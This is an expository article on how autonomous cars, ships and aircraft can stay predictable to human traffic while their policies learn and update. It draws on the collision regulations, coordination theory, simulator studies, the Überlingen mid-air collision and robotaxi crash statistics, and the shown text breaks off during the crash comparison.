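# Predictability and adaptive learning in autonomous vehicles, ships and aircraft that share public space

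## What predictability and adaptive learning mean

An autonomous vehicle, ship or aircraft senses its surroundings and steers itself for at least part of a journey. In a road vehicle, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active are called an automated driving system (ADS). The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) for a ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. These machines share roads, waterways and airspace with drivers, pedestrians, ships' officers, pilots and other people who do not control them.

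People avoid collisions largely by anticipating one another's movements. In his 1973 doctoral thesis, *Factors in the Prevention of Collisions at Sea*, Kemp calculated that ships in the Dover Strait collided about a thousand times less often than they would if they moved at random, like molecules in a gas. He did not attribute the difference to the collision regulations, noting that pedestrians crossing an open concourse do about as well without formal rules. When an autonomous machine joins the traffic, the people around it still predict its next move and act on that prediction.

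### Predictability, repeatability and the developer's foresight

Predictability is how well other users can foresee what the system will do next. Surprise is how improbable a single action was, given the observer's forecast. Both depend on the observer as well as the machine, so a kerbside stop that a local driver expects can surprise a visitor.

Engineers often use "predictable" in another sense, better called "repeatable", in which the same input produces the same output. Repeatability makes testing much easier, because an engineer can replay a recorded situation and get the same manoeuvre again. It does little for an officer on another ship. Porathe, in *Safety of autonomous shipping* (2019), pointed out that software tracking every vessel at very long range might detect a close-quarters situation long before a human navigator would, and might manoeuvre to avoid it in a way that makes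 no sense to an officer nearby. Even if the software always made the same turn for the same distant traffic, the officer would see only a ship altering course on an apparently empty sea, and could not foresee its next turn without knowing the traffic it was responding to. Human drivers are not repeatable in this sense, because they never brake at exactly the same point twice, but other people foresee their braking well enough.

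Evidence that a developer understands a system is weak evidence about what a cyclist can foresee. Conventional aviation safety methods assume that a designer can explain every aspect of a design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) acknowledges that such explanations do not extend readily to a system that learned its task. A developer may be able to repeat any test run and still be unable to predict what the software will do in a scene that nobody has tried. Software that no one can explain may also drive so ordinarily that it never surprises anyone.

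Robotics researchers add one more distinction, between predictability and legibility. Shi, Grislain and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, explain it with a robot arm that must reach one of two adjacent targets. An observer who already knows the target expects the straight, cheap path, so the straight path is the predictable one. An observer who does not know the target learns little from that path until late. An early curve away from the wrong target costs some distance and gives the goal away sooner, and this speed of inference from the first part of a movement is legibility. Other users seldom know where a vehicle is going, so on the road they need some of each. (Shi and colleagues worked with simulated arms and no human observers, so their results say nothing yet about how people read a car.)

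### How a policy is learned

A system's policy is the rule that maps what it perceives to what it does. A programmer can write a policy by hand, for instance "if another ship is approaching from starboard, slow down". A learned policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Training sets these values.

In imitation learning, developers collect records of what people did in many situations and adjust the policy's parameters until its output is close to the human action in each. For ships, Porathe suggests using tracks from the Automatic Identification System, through which large vessels broadcast their positions. Years of these tracks could show what officers in a given strait treat as "early" or "substantial" action, terms that the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea (the COLREGs) do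 not quantify. Imitation would copy local custom along with good practice. An officer on a fast ferry between Gothenburg and Frederikshavn told Porathe that his ship kept out of the way of everything that moved, whatever the regulations required. A policy trained on that ferry's tracks would suit people who know the ferry but might puzzle those who don't.

Reinforcement learning needs no human examples. The policy acts, usually in a simulator, and a scoring function written by the developers adds points for things such as progress and deducts them for near misses. Over a great many runs, training makes the actions that led to high totals more likely. It does not directly constrain behaviour that the score leaves out. If the score has no term for how strange a manoeuvre looks from outside, training may settle on one that is safe in the simulator but that no officer would ever expect. Developers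 can also train a policy by imitation first and then refine it by reinforcement, which may or may not preserve the human habits it learned.

### Frozen models, fleet updates and online learning

The timing of parameter changes matters most to other users. A frozen model keeps its parameters fixed between releases. A fleet update is a new release, often with a retrained model, that goes to all vehicles, ships or aircraft of a type. Online learning uses a system's own experience to change its parameters while it is in service.

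The FAA makes the same main distinction. It calls a system "learned" if the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control, and "learning" if the algorithm adapts in the operational environment. (It avoids the words "off-line" and "on-line" because readers might take them to refer to the Internet.) According to a passage of the FAA's roadmap quoted in Urban Air Mobility News, the assurance work for learned AI can happen during design and validation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the roadmap's warning that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance". Such adaptation may weaken the designer's original safety case.

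A frozen model can still vary its behaviour with its input. It may drive more slowly when it detects rain, for example, which is adaptation without learning. Other users can get used to such a pattern if they can observe what triggers it, but sometimes they cannot. In restricted visibility, the COLREGs drop the usual division of duties and make both ships responsible for keeping clear. Porathe notes that a ship's sensors may not classify visibility as "restricted" in the same conditions as a human lookout would. A frozen model could then switch to the rules for restricted visibility while the officer on the other ship is still applying the rules for clear weather.

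A fleet update can change how thousands of vehicles drive overnight, without any visible sign. Human drivers change their habits too, but one at a time and mostly slowly. Even an update that is better on average may contain negative flips, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Some of these may be cases where local people had learned to rely on the old behavior.

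With online learning, two ships that were identical when built may behave differently after a year at sea. Porathe thinks "lifelong" learning would probably be beneficial, and compares the software to a licensed third mate who gains experience while rising through the ranks. But he doubts that the IMO would accept software that was not certified and did not behave in a precisely predetermined way. The software's progress would be much harder to follow from outside than a mate's, a weakness in the comparison that he does not discuss. Other officers have met hundreds of third mates and have a fair idea of how experience changes them, but they have no such background with software.

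### Traffic as a coordination problem

Each driver's best action depends on what the other drivers are about to do. The economist Thomas Schelling studied such situations in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the philosopher David Lewis based *Convention* (1969) on them. The simplest version, set out in *Convention for One Thought* (2026), has two players who each choose A or B. Each gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they don't. Driving on the left or the right fits this game because neither side of the road is better in itself, and drivers only need to choose the same one.

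Lewis defined a convention as a regularity in people's behaviour in a recurring situation that meets several conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives in full. Everyone conforms to the regularity and expects everyone else to conform. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes. Everyone prefers general conformity, provided that at least all but one conform, and would have felt the same about some alternative, incompatible regularity. All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. A convention is thus arbitrary, because another would have served, and self-perpetuating, because nobody gains by being the only one to depart from it. Critics find the demand for near-complete conformity too strict, and some object that a convention also tells people how they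 ought to behave. Traffic rules plainly both set expectations and prescribe behaviour. For a machine, the expectation matters most, because a newly trained policy can depart from it without anyone having decided that it should.

Coordination sometimes requires different actions rather than matching ones. When two ships cross, for example, safety generally requires one to give way and the other to hold its course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the similar example of a dropped telephone call, which resumes only if one person rings back and the other waits. Something has to assign these roles. A traffic light can do it at a road junction. At sea, relative bearing does it, and the ship that has the other on its own starboard side gives way. Kemp recounts that Britain had a rule from 1840 to 1862 that assigned no separate roles. This "larboard helm" rule told steamers to turn to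 starboard in every encounter, whatever their positions and courses. It was simple, but it sometimes made matters worse. In Kemp's example, two ships travelling at 10 and 15 knots would have collided in 30 minutes, but both obey the rule and collide in 15 minutes.

*Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination* (Cannell, 1981) applied these ideas directly to the regulations. Cannell complained that in debates about the regulations, some people argued from personal experience and others from very general mathematics, with no agreed criteria for judging either. A small calculation supplies one such criterion.

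### Two ships meeting head-on

When two ships meet on exactly opposite courses, one heading north and the other south, the COLREGs require both to turn to starboard (right). The northbound ship then turns towards the east, the southbound ship turns towards the west, and they pass safely. They would pass just as safely if both turned to port. But if one turns to starboard and the other to port, they may collide because both are turning towards the same side.

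Suppose that each officer turns to starboard with probability *p*, independently of the other. The northbound ship turns to starboard and the southbound ship to port with probability *p*(1 − *p*), and the opposite mismatch has the same probability. The chance of conflict is therefore 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.5, where there is no convention at all, it is 50%. At 0.95 it is 9.5%, and at 0.99 it is about 2%. Near the top of the scale, each percentage point of lost reliability adds about two points of conflict. (A conflict here is not yet a collision, since real officers can correct a bad first turn.)

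Kemp tested people in this encounter on a radar simulator, with a target ship that never manoeuvred. All six experienced officers and all six cadets turned to starboard. The novices did not know the regulations, and of the thirteen with a recorded result, eight turned to starboard and five to port. If novices met one another at those rates, the formula gives a 47% chance of conflict, close to the 50% expected if each ship chose by tossing a coin. Twelve people are too few to show that trained mariners always turn to starboard. If each had only a 0.9 probability of doing so, all twelve would still turn to starboard 28% of the time.

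A variation in the same experiment had a more worrying result. Kemp shifted the tracks sideways so that the ships would have passed a mile apart, starboard side to starboard side, if neither changed course. This time, six of the twelve trained people turned to starboard, across the other ship's track, and six turned to port, away from it. They knew the convention but apparently disagreed about whether it applied here, and a convention can coordinate people only when they classify the situation the same way.

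If an autonomous ship that turns to starboard with probability *q* replaces one of the ships, the chance of conflict becomes *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). With *p* = 0.99 for the human officers and *q* = 0.95 for the machine, that chance is 5.9%. A machine that always turns to port is perfectly repeatable, but it comes into conflict with these officers in 99% of encounters. Among officers who nearly always turned to port, the same ship would rarely come into conflict. Whether a ship is predictable therefore depends on what the people around it expect, as well as on its own policy.

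### Why learning and predictability pull apart

Learning improves a policy by changing it, while other users rely on its staying as they know it. On the plain question of which way to turn, the two need not clash. If nearly everyone already turns to starboard, training that penalises conflicts will push a policy to starboard as well. (Encounters that repeat between parties who are all learning are less simple.)

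The problem is that the COLREGs require the give-way ship to take "early and substantial action" without specifying a distance. Suppose an autonomous ship has always given way at six miles but, after retraining, does so at four. It may save fuel and still keep a safe distance, so it has improved by its developer's measures. But an officer on another ship who is used to it turning at six miles sees it hold its course at five and has to decide whether it has detected her ship. The COLREGs allow her to manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the other ship is not taking appropriate action. Her experience, which was sound until the update, may mislead her into doing so just as the autonomous ship begins its turn, and the two manoeuvres may then work against each other.

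The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June, includes both qualities in adjacent draft principles. Principle 4 is that self-driving vehicles "should adapt driving to road and weather conditions". Principle 5 is that they "should behave in a predictable manner", which includes behaving in a way that other road users understand. A frozen model can satisfy Principle 4, and the two principles are fairly easy to reconcile when a vehicle is adapting to rain or ice that everyone can see. Respondents to an earlier call for evidence described learning in the stricter sense, listing continuous learning shared across the fleet among the behaviours peculiar to automated vehicles. The Department for Transport wrote no principle for it and suggested that conditions attached to a vehicle's authorisation could require companies to share what they learn. A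 developer could then be required both to spread each lesson through the fleet and to keep its vehicles predictable to the people around them, and the draft does not rank one requirement above the other.

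## Establishing what other users expect

To make a machine predictable, a developer first has to write down the behaviour that other users already rely on. Published rules cover some of this behaviour, but the rest is custom, which developers can discover only by asking people or watching traffic. A useful description of each behaviour gives the situation, the expected action, roughly when it should come, and who expects it.

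### The collision regulations at sea

When two ships meet, the COLREGs give each a role that depends on how they approach one another. NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules* lists three main encounters for power-driven ships in sight of one another. Under Rule 13, an overtaking ship must keep clear of the ship it is overtaking. A ship is overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind that ship's beam (the line straight out from its side). Under Rule 14, ships meeting head-on both turn to starboard. Under Rule 15, a ship must give way to a ship crossing on its starboard side and, in the wording Porathe quotes, should "avoid crossing ahead of the other vessel" if circumstances allow.

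An officer who is unsure whether their ship is overtaking another, or meeting one head-on, must assume that it is. This rule would settle some disagreements of the kind Kemp found in his simulator, but only among officers who realise they are unsure. A later change in bearing does not turn an overtaking ship into a crossing one, and it must keep clear until it is "finally past and clear".

Rule 16 requires the give-way ship to take "early and substantial action". Under Rule 8, a change of course or speed should be large enough to be "readily apparent to another vessel observing visually or by radar", and ships should avoid a succession of small changes. Six turns of five degrees put a ship on the same heading as one turn of thirty, but an officer some miles away may miss all six. *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023) cites advice from Cockcroft and Lameijer's guide to the rules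 that a give-way ship passing astern should turn far enough to bring the other ship onto her opposite bow. At night, the officer on the other ship then sees a green sidelight change to red.

That other ship is the stand-on vessel, and Rule 17 requires it to keep its course and speed so that the give-way ship can plan around a fixed path. The stand-on ship may manoeuvre if the give-way ship is evidently failing to act, and must do so once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can no longer prevent a collision alone. If the stand-on ship acts early in a crossing, it should avoid turning to port for a ship on its port side, because the other ship's expected turn to starboard would bring the two together. The U.S. Coast Guard (1973) noted that the 1972 rules, then new, let the stand-on ship act somewhat earlier than before. The rules do not specify the distance at which it may or must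 act.

Rule 2 covers what the other rules miss. Following the rules does not excuse an officer who neglects a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen", and special circumstances may make it necessary to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger. Porathe concludes that after an accident there is a good chance that somebody has violated one half of Rule 2 or the other. Weber and colleagues describe two ships meeting head-on, one of which has shallow water to starboard and cannot safely make the turn that Rule 14 requires. A good officer on the other ship would see this on the chart and make an early, bold turn to starboard so that the first ship could hold its course. The first ship's officer might also explain the difficulty by VHF radio. Experienced officers may expect this of one another, but a programmer would not find it in Rule 14.

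These expectations also apply to autonomous ships. The IMO's non-mandatory safety code for autonomous cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more took effect on 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* reports that the code incorporates the COLREGs by reference but does not yet require a ship to be able to evaluate sound signals or VHF calls. An officer who radios an autonomous ship about the shallow water may therefore get no answer.

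### Right of way and lost links in the air

Aviation assigns roles in much the same way. Under Annex 2 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, two aircraft that meet head-on both turn right. When two converge at about the same height, the one that has the other on its right gives way, and the other holds its heading and speed. Powered aeroplanes give way to airships, gliders and balloons. The aircraft giving way must not pass over, under or in front of the other unless it passes "well clear".

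Pilots have always judged "well clear" by eye. A remote pilot cannot do that, so RTCA, a US standards body, defined it numerically for larger unmanned aircraft in DO-365, its standard for detect-and-avoid equipment. Roughly, an aircraft fails to stay well clear if it is on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically of another, with 35 seconds or less to go. Developers can use these numbers to determine when the equipment must act, but the pilot of a light aircraft has probably never heard of them and so cannot use them to know what to expect. For small drones, US rules avoid the problem of deciding which aircraft gives way by making the drone yield to every other aircraft.

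A remotely piloted aircraft also needs a plan for losing the radio link to its pilot, so the operator programs a route before the flight. Typically the aircraft flies to a holding point, circles there while it tries to regain the link, and then goes to a chosen landing site. In US controlled airspace, the controller should know the plan in advance, and the aircraft's transponder can transmit a special code, 7400, to show that the link is lost. The controller can then keep other traffic away from the planned route.

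Pilots whose radios fail follow public rules that every instrument pilot learns. But an uncrewed aircraft's lost-link plan, which it follows when it loses contact with its remote pilot, may differ from one flight to the next, so only people who have the plan can predict what the aircraft will do. The plan also helps them only if the aircraft follows it exactly. If the software chose a shorter route home after losing the link, the aircraft would save some fuel, but the air traffic controller's information about its route would be wrong.

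### Priority and custom on the road

Road priority varies by country. In much of continental Europe, a driver at an unmarked junction gives way to traffic from the right, while in Britain nobody has priority at an unmarked crossroads. At an American all-way stop, the first to arrive goes first, and if two arrive together, the one on the right goes first. The rules do not define "together" or specify how far a driver may creep forward to claim a turn. They also may not specify who should pull in on a street narrowed by parked cars.

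Local custom covers situations that the rules don't, and sometimes contradicts the rules. In Pittsburgh, when the light turns green, many drivers going straight let the first oncoming car turn left across their path, although the law gives priority to the drivers going straight. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there, yet many British drivers flash them to mean "after you". An automated vehicle that waits when a driver flashes is following the Code but will probably annoy that driver. If it goes, it is relying on a signal that the Code tells drivers not to trust.

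### The same rules, different manoeuvres

Weber and colleagues ran simulations for Lighthouse, a Swedish maritime research centre, to test how much the gaps in the COLREGs matter for collision-avoidance software. They used two algorithms. AIM, from the marine technology company Wärtsilä, plans a new route when another ship is going to enter the "safety domain", an off-centre oval around its own ship, within a set time to the closest point of approach. SHIPMAN, from SEAMADE, reacts at a set distance and, in a crossing, steers the give-way ship towards a point astern of the other.

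Even the meaning of "early" differed. With AIM's trigger set at 12 minutes, a 20-knot container feeder gave way to a crossing tanker at 4.8 nautical miles. SHIPMAN's trigger for crossings was 30 ship lengths, which for a ship as long as that feeder (169 metres) comes to about 2.7 miles. When Weber and colleagues changed AIM's trigger to 18, 12, 6 and 3 minutes in a coastal crossing, AIM proposed different types of manoeuvre, rather than the same one started later. (A navigational mark nearby probably influenced the proposals too.)

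The safety domain had stranger effects. In one open-sea crossing, the feeder would have passed half a mile ahead of the tanker. The feeder's domain reached only 0.37 miles forward, so AIM did not at first treat the tanker as a danger. As the ships closed, AIM's decisions fluctuated before it turned the feeder to starboard. The new path entered the tanker's domain, which reached a full mile forward, so the tanker also turned to starboard, although it was supposed to keep its course and speed. That opened a gap, and the feeder turned back to port. In the overtaking runs, the overtaken ship never kept its course and speed either, as Rule 17 requires. Head-on meetings in open water all ended safely and within the rules, but with shallow water to starboard, AIM turned one ship to port, against Rule 14.

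Weber and colleagues attribute some of the erratic tracks to AIM's lack of memory. After each manoeuvre, it plans again from its new route without considering the encounter that led to the manoeuvre. Under the COLREGs, an officer is expected to remember the encounter, at least when overtaking, because the duty to keep out of the way lasts until the ships are clear of each other.

They also ran three-ship encounters at three places in Scandinavian and Baltic waters, using layouts that human navigators had handled in an earlier project. The human tracks were orderly, even though people also interpret the rules differently from one another. The algorithms' tracks ranged from fairly orderly to erratic, depending on the settings. In one set of runs that mixed AIM on its default settings with SHIPMAN, the tracks looked much like the human ones, so mixing algorithms from different developers need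 not cause disorder.

The comparison was by eye, without statistics. Every run had calm water and good visibility, and none combined human officers with autonomous ships. Most of the findings come from AIM, an unfinished decision aid whose suggestions an officer would normally accept or reject, and which Wärtsilä did not intend for automatic use. Some of the variation was also error under the COLREGs, which allow a ship to give way at 4.8 miles or at 2.7 but do not allow a stand-on ship to turn merely because its own safety margin is too large. Still, Weber and colleagues produced all these differences by changing settings that a person could read, and a learned policy may have no such settings.

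They conclude that autonomous ships need universal standards and a common set of algorithms that reflect how professional mariners act. Porathe, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, opposes putting numbers into the regulations because, he argues, the text would be very long, still miss cases, and become outdated as ships and training changed. He wants the precision in the algorithms. The two positions are compatible if developers agree on numbers for a particular strait in a technical standard and leave the COLREGs unchanged. Common numbers would make autonomous ships predictable to one another, but they would help human officers only if they were close to what officers in that strait already do.

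### Recording what people expect

To compare expectations, people need to use the same words for the same behaviour, and a taxonomy supplies those words. BSI Flex 1891, from the British standards body BSI, sets requirements for a hierarchical taxonomy of the behaviours of automated driving systems and other road users. It ties the associated competencies to an operational design domain, the conditions (such as place, weather, speed and traffic) in which a system is designed to operate. BSI wrote it for developers, test houses and approval agencies concerned with vehicles that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over (Level 3), or that need nobody to take over within their design domain (Level 4). Its first version was open for public comment until 31 July 2025.

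In such a hierarchy, "give way" might sit above "give way to a pedestrian waiting at a crossing", with separate entries for slowing, stopping and moving off again. A developer and a test house could then tell whether they were discussing the same manoeuvre. The taxonomy would not show whether pedestrians in Leeds expect a car to stop one metre or five metres short of the crossing, so someone would have to collect that information separately.

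One way to find out what other users expect is to ask. For *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They first asked open questions about what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre, then showed a video in which an automated vehicle taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but vehicles may not cross the solid double yellow lines to enter it. The experts said what they thought everyone would do next and why, and where people's intentions might conflict.

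Suryana and colleagues sorted the answers into 13 categories of reasons, ranging from moral principles to braking and steering. The experts consistently put safety first, and they were flexible about obeying traffic rules when the context seemed to justify it. Their answers can help developers find considerations they have overlooked, but are weaker evidence of what other users expect, because specialists answered on behalf of the cyclist and the oncoming driver, and 13 of the 18 worked in the Netherlands or the United States. A study would come closer to measuring predictability if it asked cyclists to watch the clip, predict the vehicle's next move and say how sure they are.

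Traffic records show how people behave when they aren't being interviewed. Weber and colleagues describe an analysis by Vestre and others of 13 days of Automatic Identification System (AIS) tracks from Norwegian waters. On average, ships took avoiding action 18 to 20 minutes before their closest approach and passed about 0.6 nautical miles apart, though both figures varied widely. Porathe quotes Nautical Institute guidance that officers should aim to pass 2 miles apart in the open sea and 1 mile apart in restricted waters. The Norwegian ships passed closer than this on average, and a policy trained on their tracks would learn to do the same.

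The tracks omit much of what shaped each decision, according to Weber and colleagues. The tracks do not include the weather, the visibility, radio conversations or small boats that carry no AIS transmitter. A safety domain drawn from passing distances shows how close two ships came, but not when either acted. When several ships are present, an analyst often cannot tell which one prompted a turn. Behaviour that is normal in the tracks may also be unsafe or break the rules. An analyst could reduce these problems by adding weather records and then asking local officers which of a sample of encounters they would have found alarming.

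### When law and practice disagree

Porathe reports that the ferries between Helsingborg in Sweden and Helsingør in Denmark customarily keep out of the way in most situations, even though the COLREGs sometimes make them the stand-on ship. Suppose the COLREGs require an autonomous cargo ship to give way to one of these ferries. The ferry will hold its course if it follows the regulations, but turn if it follows local custom. A cargo ship programmed only with the regulations would turn, and if the ferry also turned, the two manoeuvres might cancel out. If the cargo ship relied on the custom and held its course, it would break Rule 16 and endanger a ferry whose relief captain was following the regulations.

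Developers of road vehicles have already faced conflicts between traffic law and common driving habits. Many American drivers roll slowly through an all-way stop when nobody else is near. Tesla programmed its driver-assistance software to do the same under certain conditions, at up to 5.6 miles per hour. In early 2022, after talks with the US road safety regulator, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars to remove the feature. The habit probably surprised few people, but it was illegal, and a manufacturer cannot easily defend programming a car to break the law. A full stop can surprise the driver behind, but that driver knows the law requires it.

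If automated vehicles strictly obey traffic law, a visitor can look up what to expect from them. But the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed were willing to bend the law in the cyclist case, where obeying the lines could leave the vehicle, and everyone behind it, following a bicycle for miles. Suryana and colleagues propose allowing limited departures when strict obedience would undermine important values and the vehicle has a good justification. Other users see the departure but not the justification, so an oncoming driver who meets an automated vehicle on her side of a double line cannot tell whether it crossed for a good reason or because of a fault.

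It is often better to act before law and custom can diverge. The cargo ship could slow down several miles off, while the ferry's officer still has no reason to turn. That satisfies Rule 16 and leaves a safe gap whichever habit the ferry follows. Slowing down causes some delay, and in crowded water there may be no room to do it. If early action isn't possible, the developer has to choose between law and custom, and should record the choice and which users it is likely to surprise.

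### Will people exploit a vehicle that always yields?

People may take advantage of a vehicle that is cautious and predictable. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Adam Millard-Ball (2018) analysed a pedestrian and a car at a crossing as a game of chicken, in which each would rather go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. Human drivers usually stop, but a sensible pedestrian hesitates because the driver may be distracted, drunk or aggressive. If an automated vehicle always stops, the pedestrian no longer has that reason to hesitate.

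Even a very small chance that a car won't stop can deter a pedestrian from crossing. Let *b* be the benefit to her of crossing now instead of waiting, *h* the harm of being hit, and *p* the probability that the car fails to stop. Crossing is worthwhile if (1 − *p*)*b* is greater than *ph*, or equivalently if *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *h*). If she considers being hit 100,000 times as bad as a short wait, a risk of about 1 in 100,000 is enough to stop her from crossing. If *p* = 0, she always crosses, and on a busy street the car may hardly move.

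*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) models two road users moving towards the same point, each choosing a faster or slower speed at every step. In this model, when position is the only way to signal intent, the best strategies for both sides must include a small probability of letting a collision happen. Programming a car that way is undesirable, so Fox and colleagues took the result as a reason to look for other kinds of signalling and control.

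A lesser penalty could replace the threat of a crash, and Camara and Fox later explored one, the discomfort that people feel when a vehicle comes too close. But by the same algebra, if the discomfort is only twice as bad as the wait, the car has to inflict it in at least a third of encounters to deter anyone, and a developer would then be deliberately frightening people.

Braking distance alone gives pedestrians some reason not to step in front of an automated car. The Highway Code gives 14 metres as the typical braking distance from 30 miles per hour, excluding reaction time. Someone who steps out ten metres in front of a car at that speed may be hit even if it brakes immediately, so *p* does not fall to zero at close range. People may also be unable to tell an automated vehicle from one with a human driver, and will then hesitate as before. Cities could enforce crossing laws, put up barriers,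 or decide that they like streets where pedestrians go first, an outcome that Millard-Ball took seriously. The models assume that pedestrians are self-interested and know the vehicle's policy, and only observation over time can show how well real pedestrians fit that description.

Always yielding makes a vehicle exploitable, but a vehicle can be predictable without always yielding. For example, a car could always proceed on a green light while a pedestrian stands at the kerb, and always brake once the pedestrian steps into the road. Both responses are easy to predict, though a determined pedestrian could still exploit the second. The randomised strategy in the game would reduce exploitation, but only by making it impossible to predict with certainty what the vehicle will do in any single encounter. At sea, an autonomous ship that always gave way would break its duty under Rule 17 to stand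 on, and might turn into the path of a give-way ship that was already acting correctly.

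## What happens when a machine surprises other users

The risk of collision from surprising manoeuvres depends on how often a machine makes them, how often someone is close enough to be affected, and how often that person fails to compensate. Simulator experiments mostly study the last of these. Crash records leave out the cases where someone avoided the collision, and they seldom include what the other person expected the machine to do.

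### Ships' officers and a vessel that breaks the rules

*Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems* (Baldvinsson, 2025), a master's thesis at UiT The Arctic University of Norway, examines how officers cope with unexpected behaviour at sea. In a high-fidelity simulator, seven experienced navigators handled close encounters with another vessel that did not behave as they would normally expect. Baldvinsson recorded their manoeuvres, tracked their eyes, interviewed them after the scenarios and had them rate their workload on NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire.

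All seven thought that the other vessel was not complying with the rules. They had little trust in it and found it harder to keep a clear picture of the situation. They also changed how they manoeuvred from one scenario to another. Baldvinsson suggests that they may have been protecting their safety margins under a heavier mental load. If so, a ship can surprise a competent officer without causing an accident, but the officer has less attention left for other traffic.

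The workload result is harder to interpret. Navigators who reported more effort tended to spend less time actively manoeuvring (a correlation of −0.54, p = 0.045). Perhaps they put the effort into watching the other ship and wondering what it would do, or perhaps navigators who acted readily felt less strained. That correlation and p-value imply about 14 observations, so each navigator probably contributed two. Because two readings from one person are not independent, the p-value overstates the evidence. Baldvinsson also compared many eye-tracking measures with the manoeuvres, and with so many comparisons a few will look significant by chance.

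The outcome of one navigator's VHF radio calls seemed to affect how predictable the other vessel appeared and how the work was spread over the encounter. One person's experience cannot establish that radio contact helps, but it makes it seem more important that the IMO's code does not yet require an autonomous ship to evaluate VHF calls.

The thesis gives no estimate of how often a surprised officer would collide, and interviews with seven people could not have provided one. Autonomous vessels came up in the interviews only hypothetically. The navigators were reacting to a ship that behaved badly, and officers who knew a machine was steering might react differently, for instance by giving the ship more room from the start.

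### Drivers meeting an automated car

*Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) describes a gap in research on drivers. Engineers usually test a controller against simulated drivers, while researchers who study real drivers usually have them meet a "dummy" car that follows a programmed path and does not react to them. Neither kind of experiment shows how a person and a responsive machine adjust to each other.

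The exceptions are small studies. Sadigh and colleagues, who introduced one of the most influential of these controllers, tested it with eight people who saw the road from above, and systematically analysed little beyond whether the human yielded. Li and colleagues tested 24 people at junctions, asked how safe and comfortable they felt, and recorded their brain activity. But each person encountered the automated car only three times, which is hardly enough to learn how it behaves.

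Scarì and colleagues put the controller from the Sadigh experiment into a simulated motorway merge with human drivers. The controller predicts how the other driver will respond to each manoeuvre it might make, then picks the one with the best score. For comparison, they measured merges between two human drivers. They recorded whether the merge succeeded, how safe the driver felt, how hard the driver had to work, and how the driver rated the other car for qualities such as aggressiveness and predictability.

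Scarì and colleagues found that the four measures together revealed critical differences in drivers' experiences, and they argue that technical performance alone is not enough to judge a controller. A controller that relies on other drivers to brake could merge successfully every time by cutting in on them, but those drivers might still describe it as aggressive and hard to predict.

People in a simulator may brake later or take more chances than they would on a road, because a simulated crash can't hurt them. Brown and colleagues avoided this problem by studying public videos of drivers reacting to a real automated vehicle. These examples are more realistic, but they can't be compared systematically because no two drivers faced the same situation.

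### Two crews, two instructions

An aviation accident shows how little time there may be to recover. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their equipment exchanges signals and selects opposite manoeuvres, so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

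One controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while technicians worked on the radar and telephone systems. He noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. The aircraft collided about 36 seconds after the TCAS advisories, and all 71 people aboard died.

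Each crew could reasonably expect the other aircraft to stay clear. The Boeing's crew was following TCAS, which assigns the two aircraft opposite manoeuvres, and the Tupolev's crew was following the controller responsible for separating the traffic. Like Kemp's officers in the offset encounter, they were applying different rules. The German accident investigation bureau found in its 2004 report that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller tells them otherwise.

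TCAS used fixed logic at Überlingen, so the accident is not evidence about learned behaviour. Its two opening advisories were compatible. The accident does show that a repeatable machine can coordinate a safe manoeuvre and still be part of a collision if someone follows a different instruction. TCAS also responded poorly when the Tupolev departed from the plan. As both aircraft descended, it issued the Boeing's crew an advisory to descend faster instead of reversing the first one. Engineers later improved the reversal logic. Designers of any automated system can conclude that it needs a response for when other users don't act as its design assumes, though a single accident can't show how often this happens.

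### Who hits whom on the road

Only robotaxis have travelled far enough in mixed traffic to give useful collision rates. The most detailed independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers. Its July preprint, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024.

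Companies have had to report even trivial contacts, whereas human drivers often fail to report real crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the company's description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Across all companies, they answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 159 of 736 crashes. For Waymo vehicles without a human driver, this left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, compared with about 900,000 crashes in 222 billion miles for human drivers. Both figures exclude motorways.

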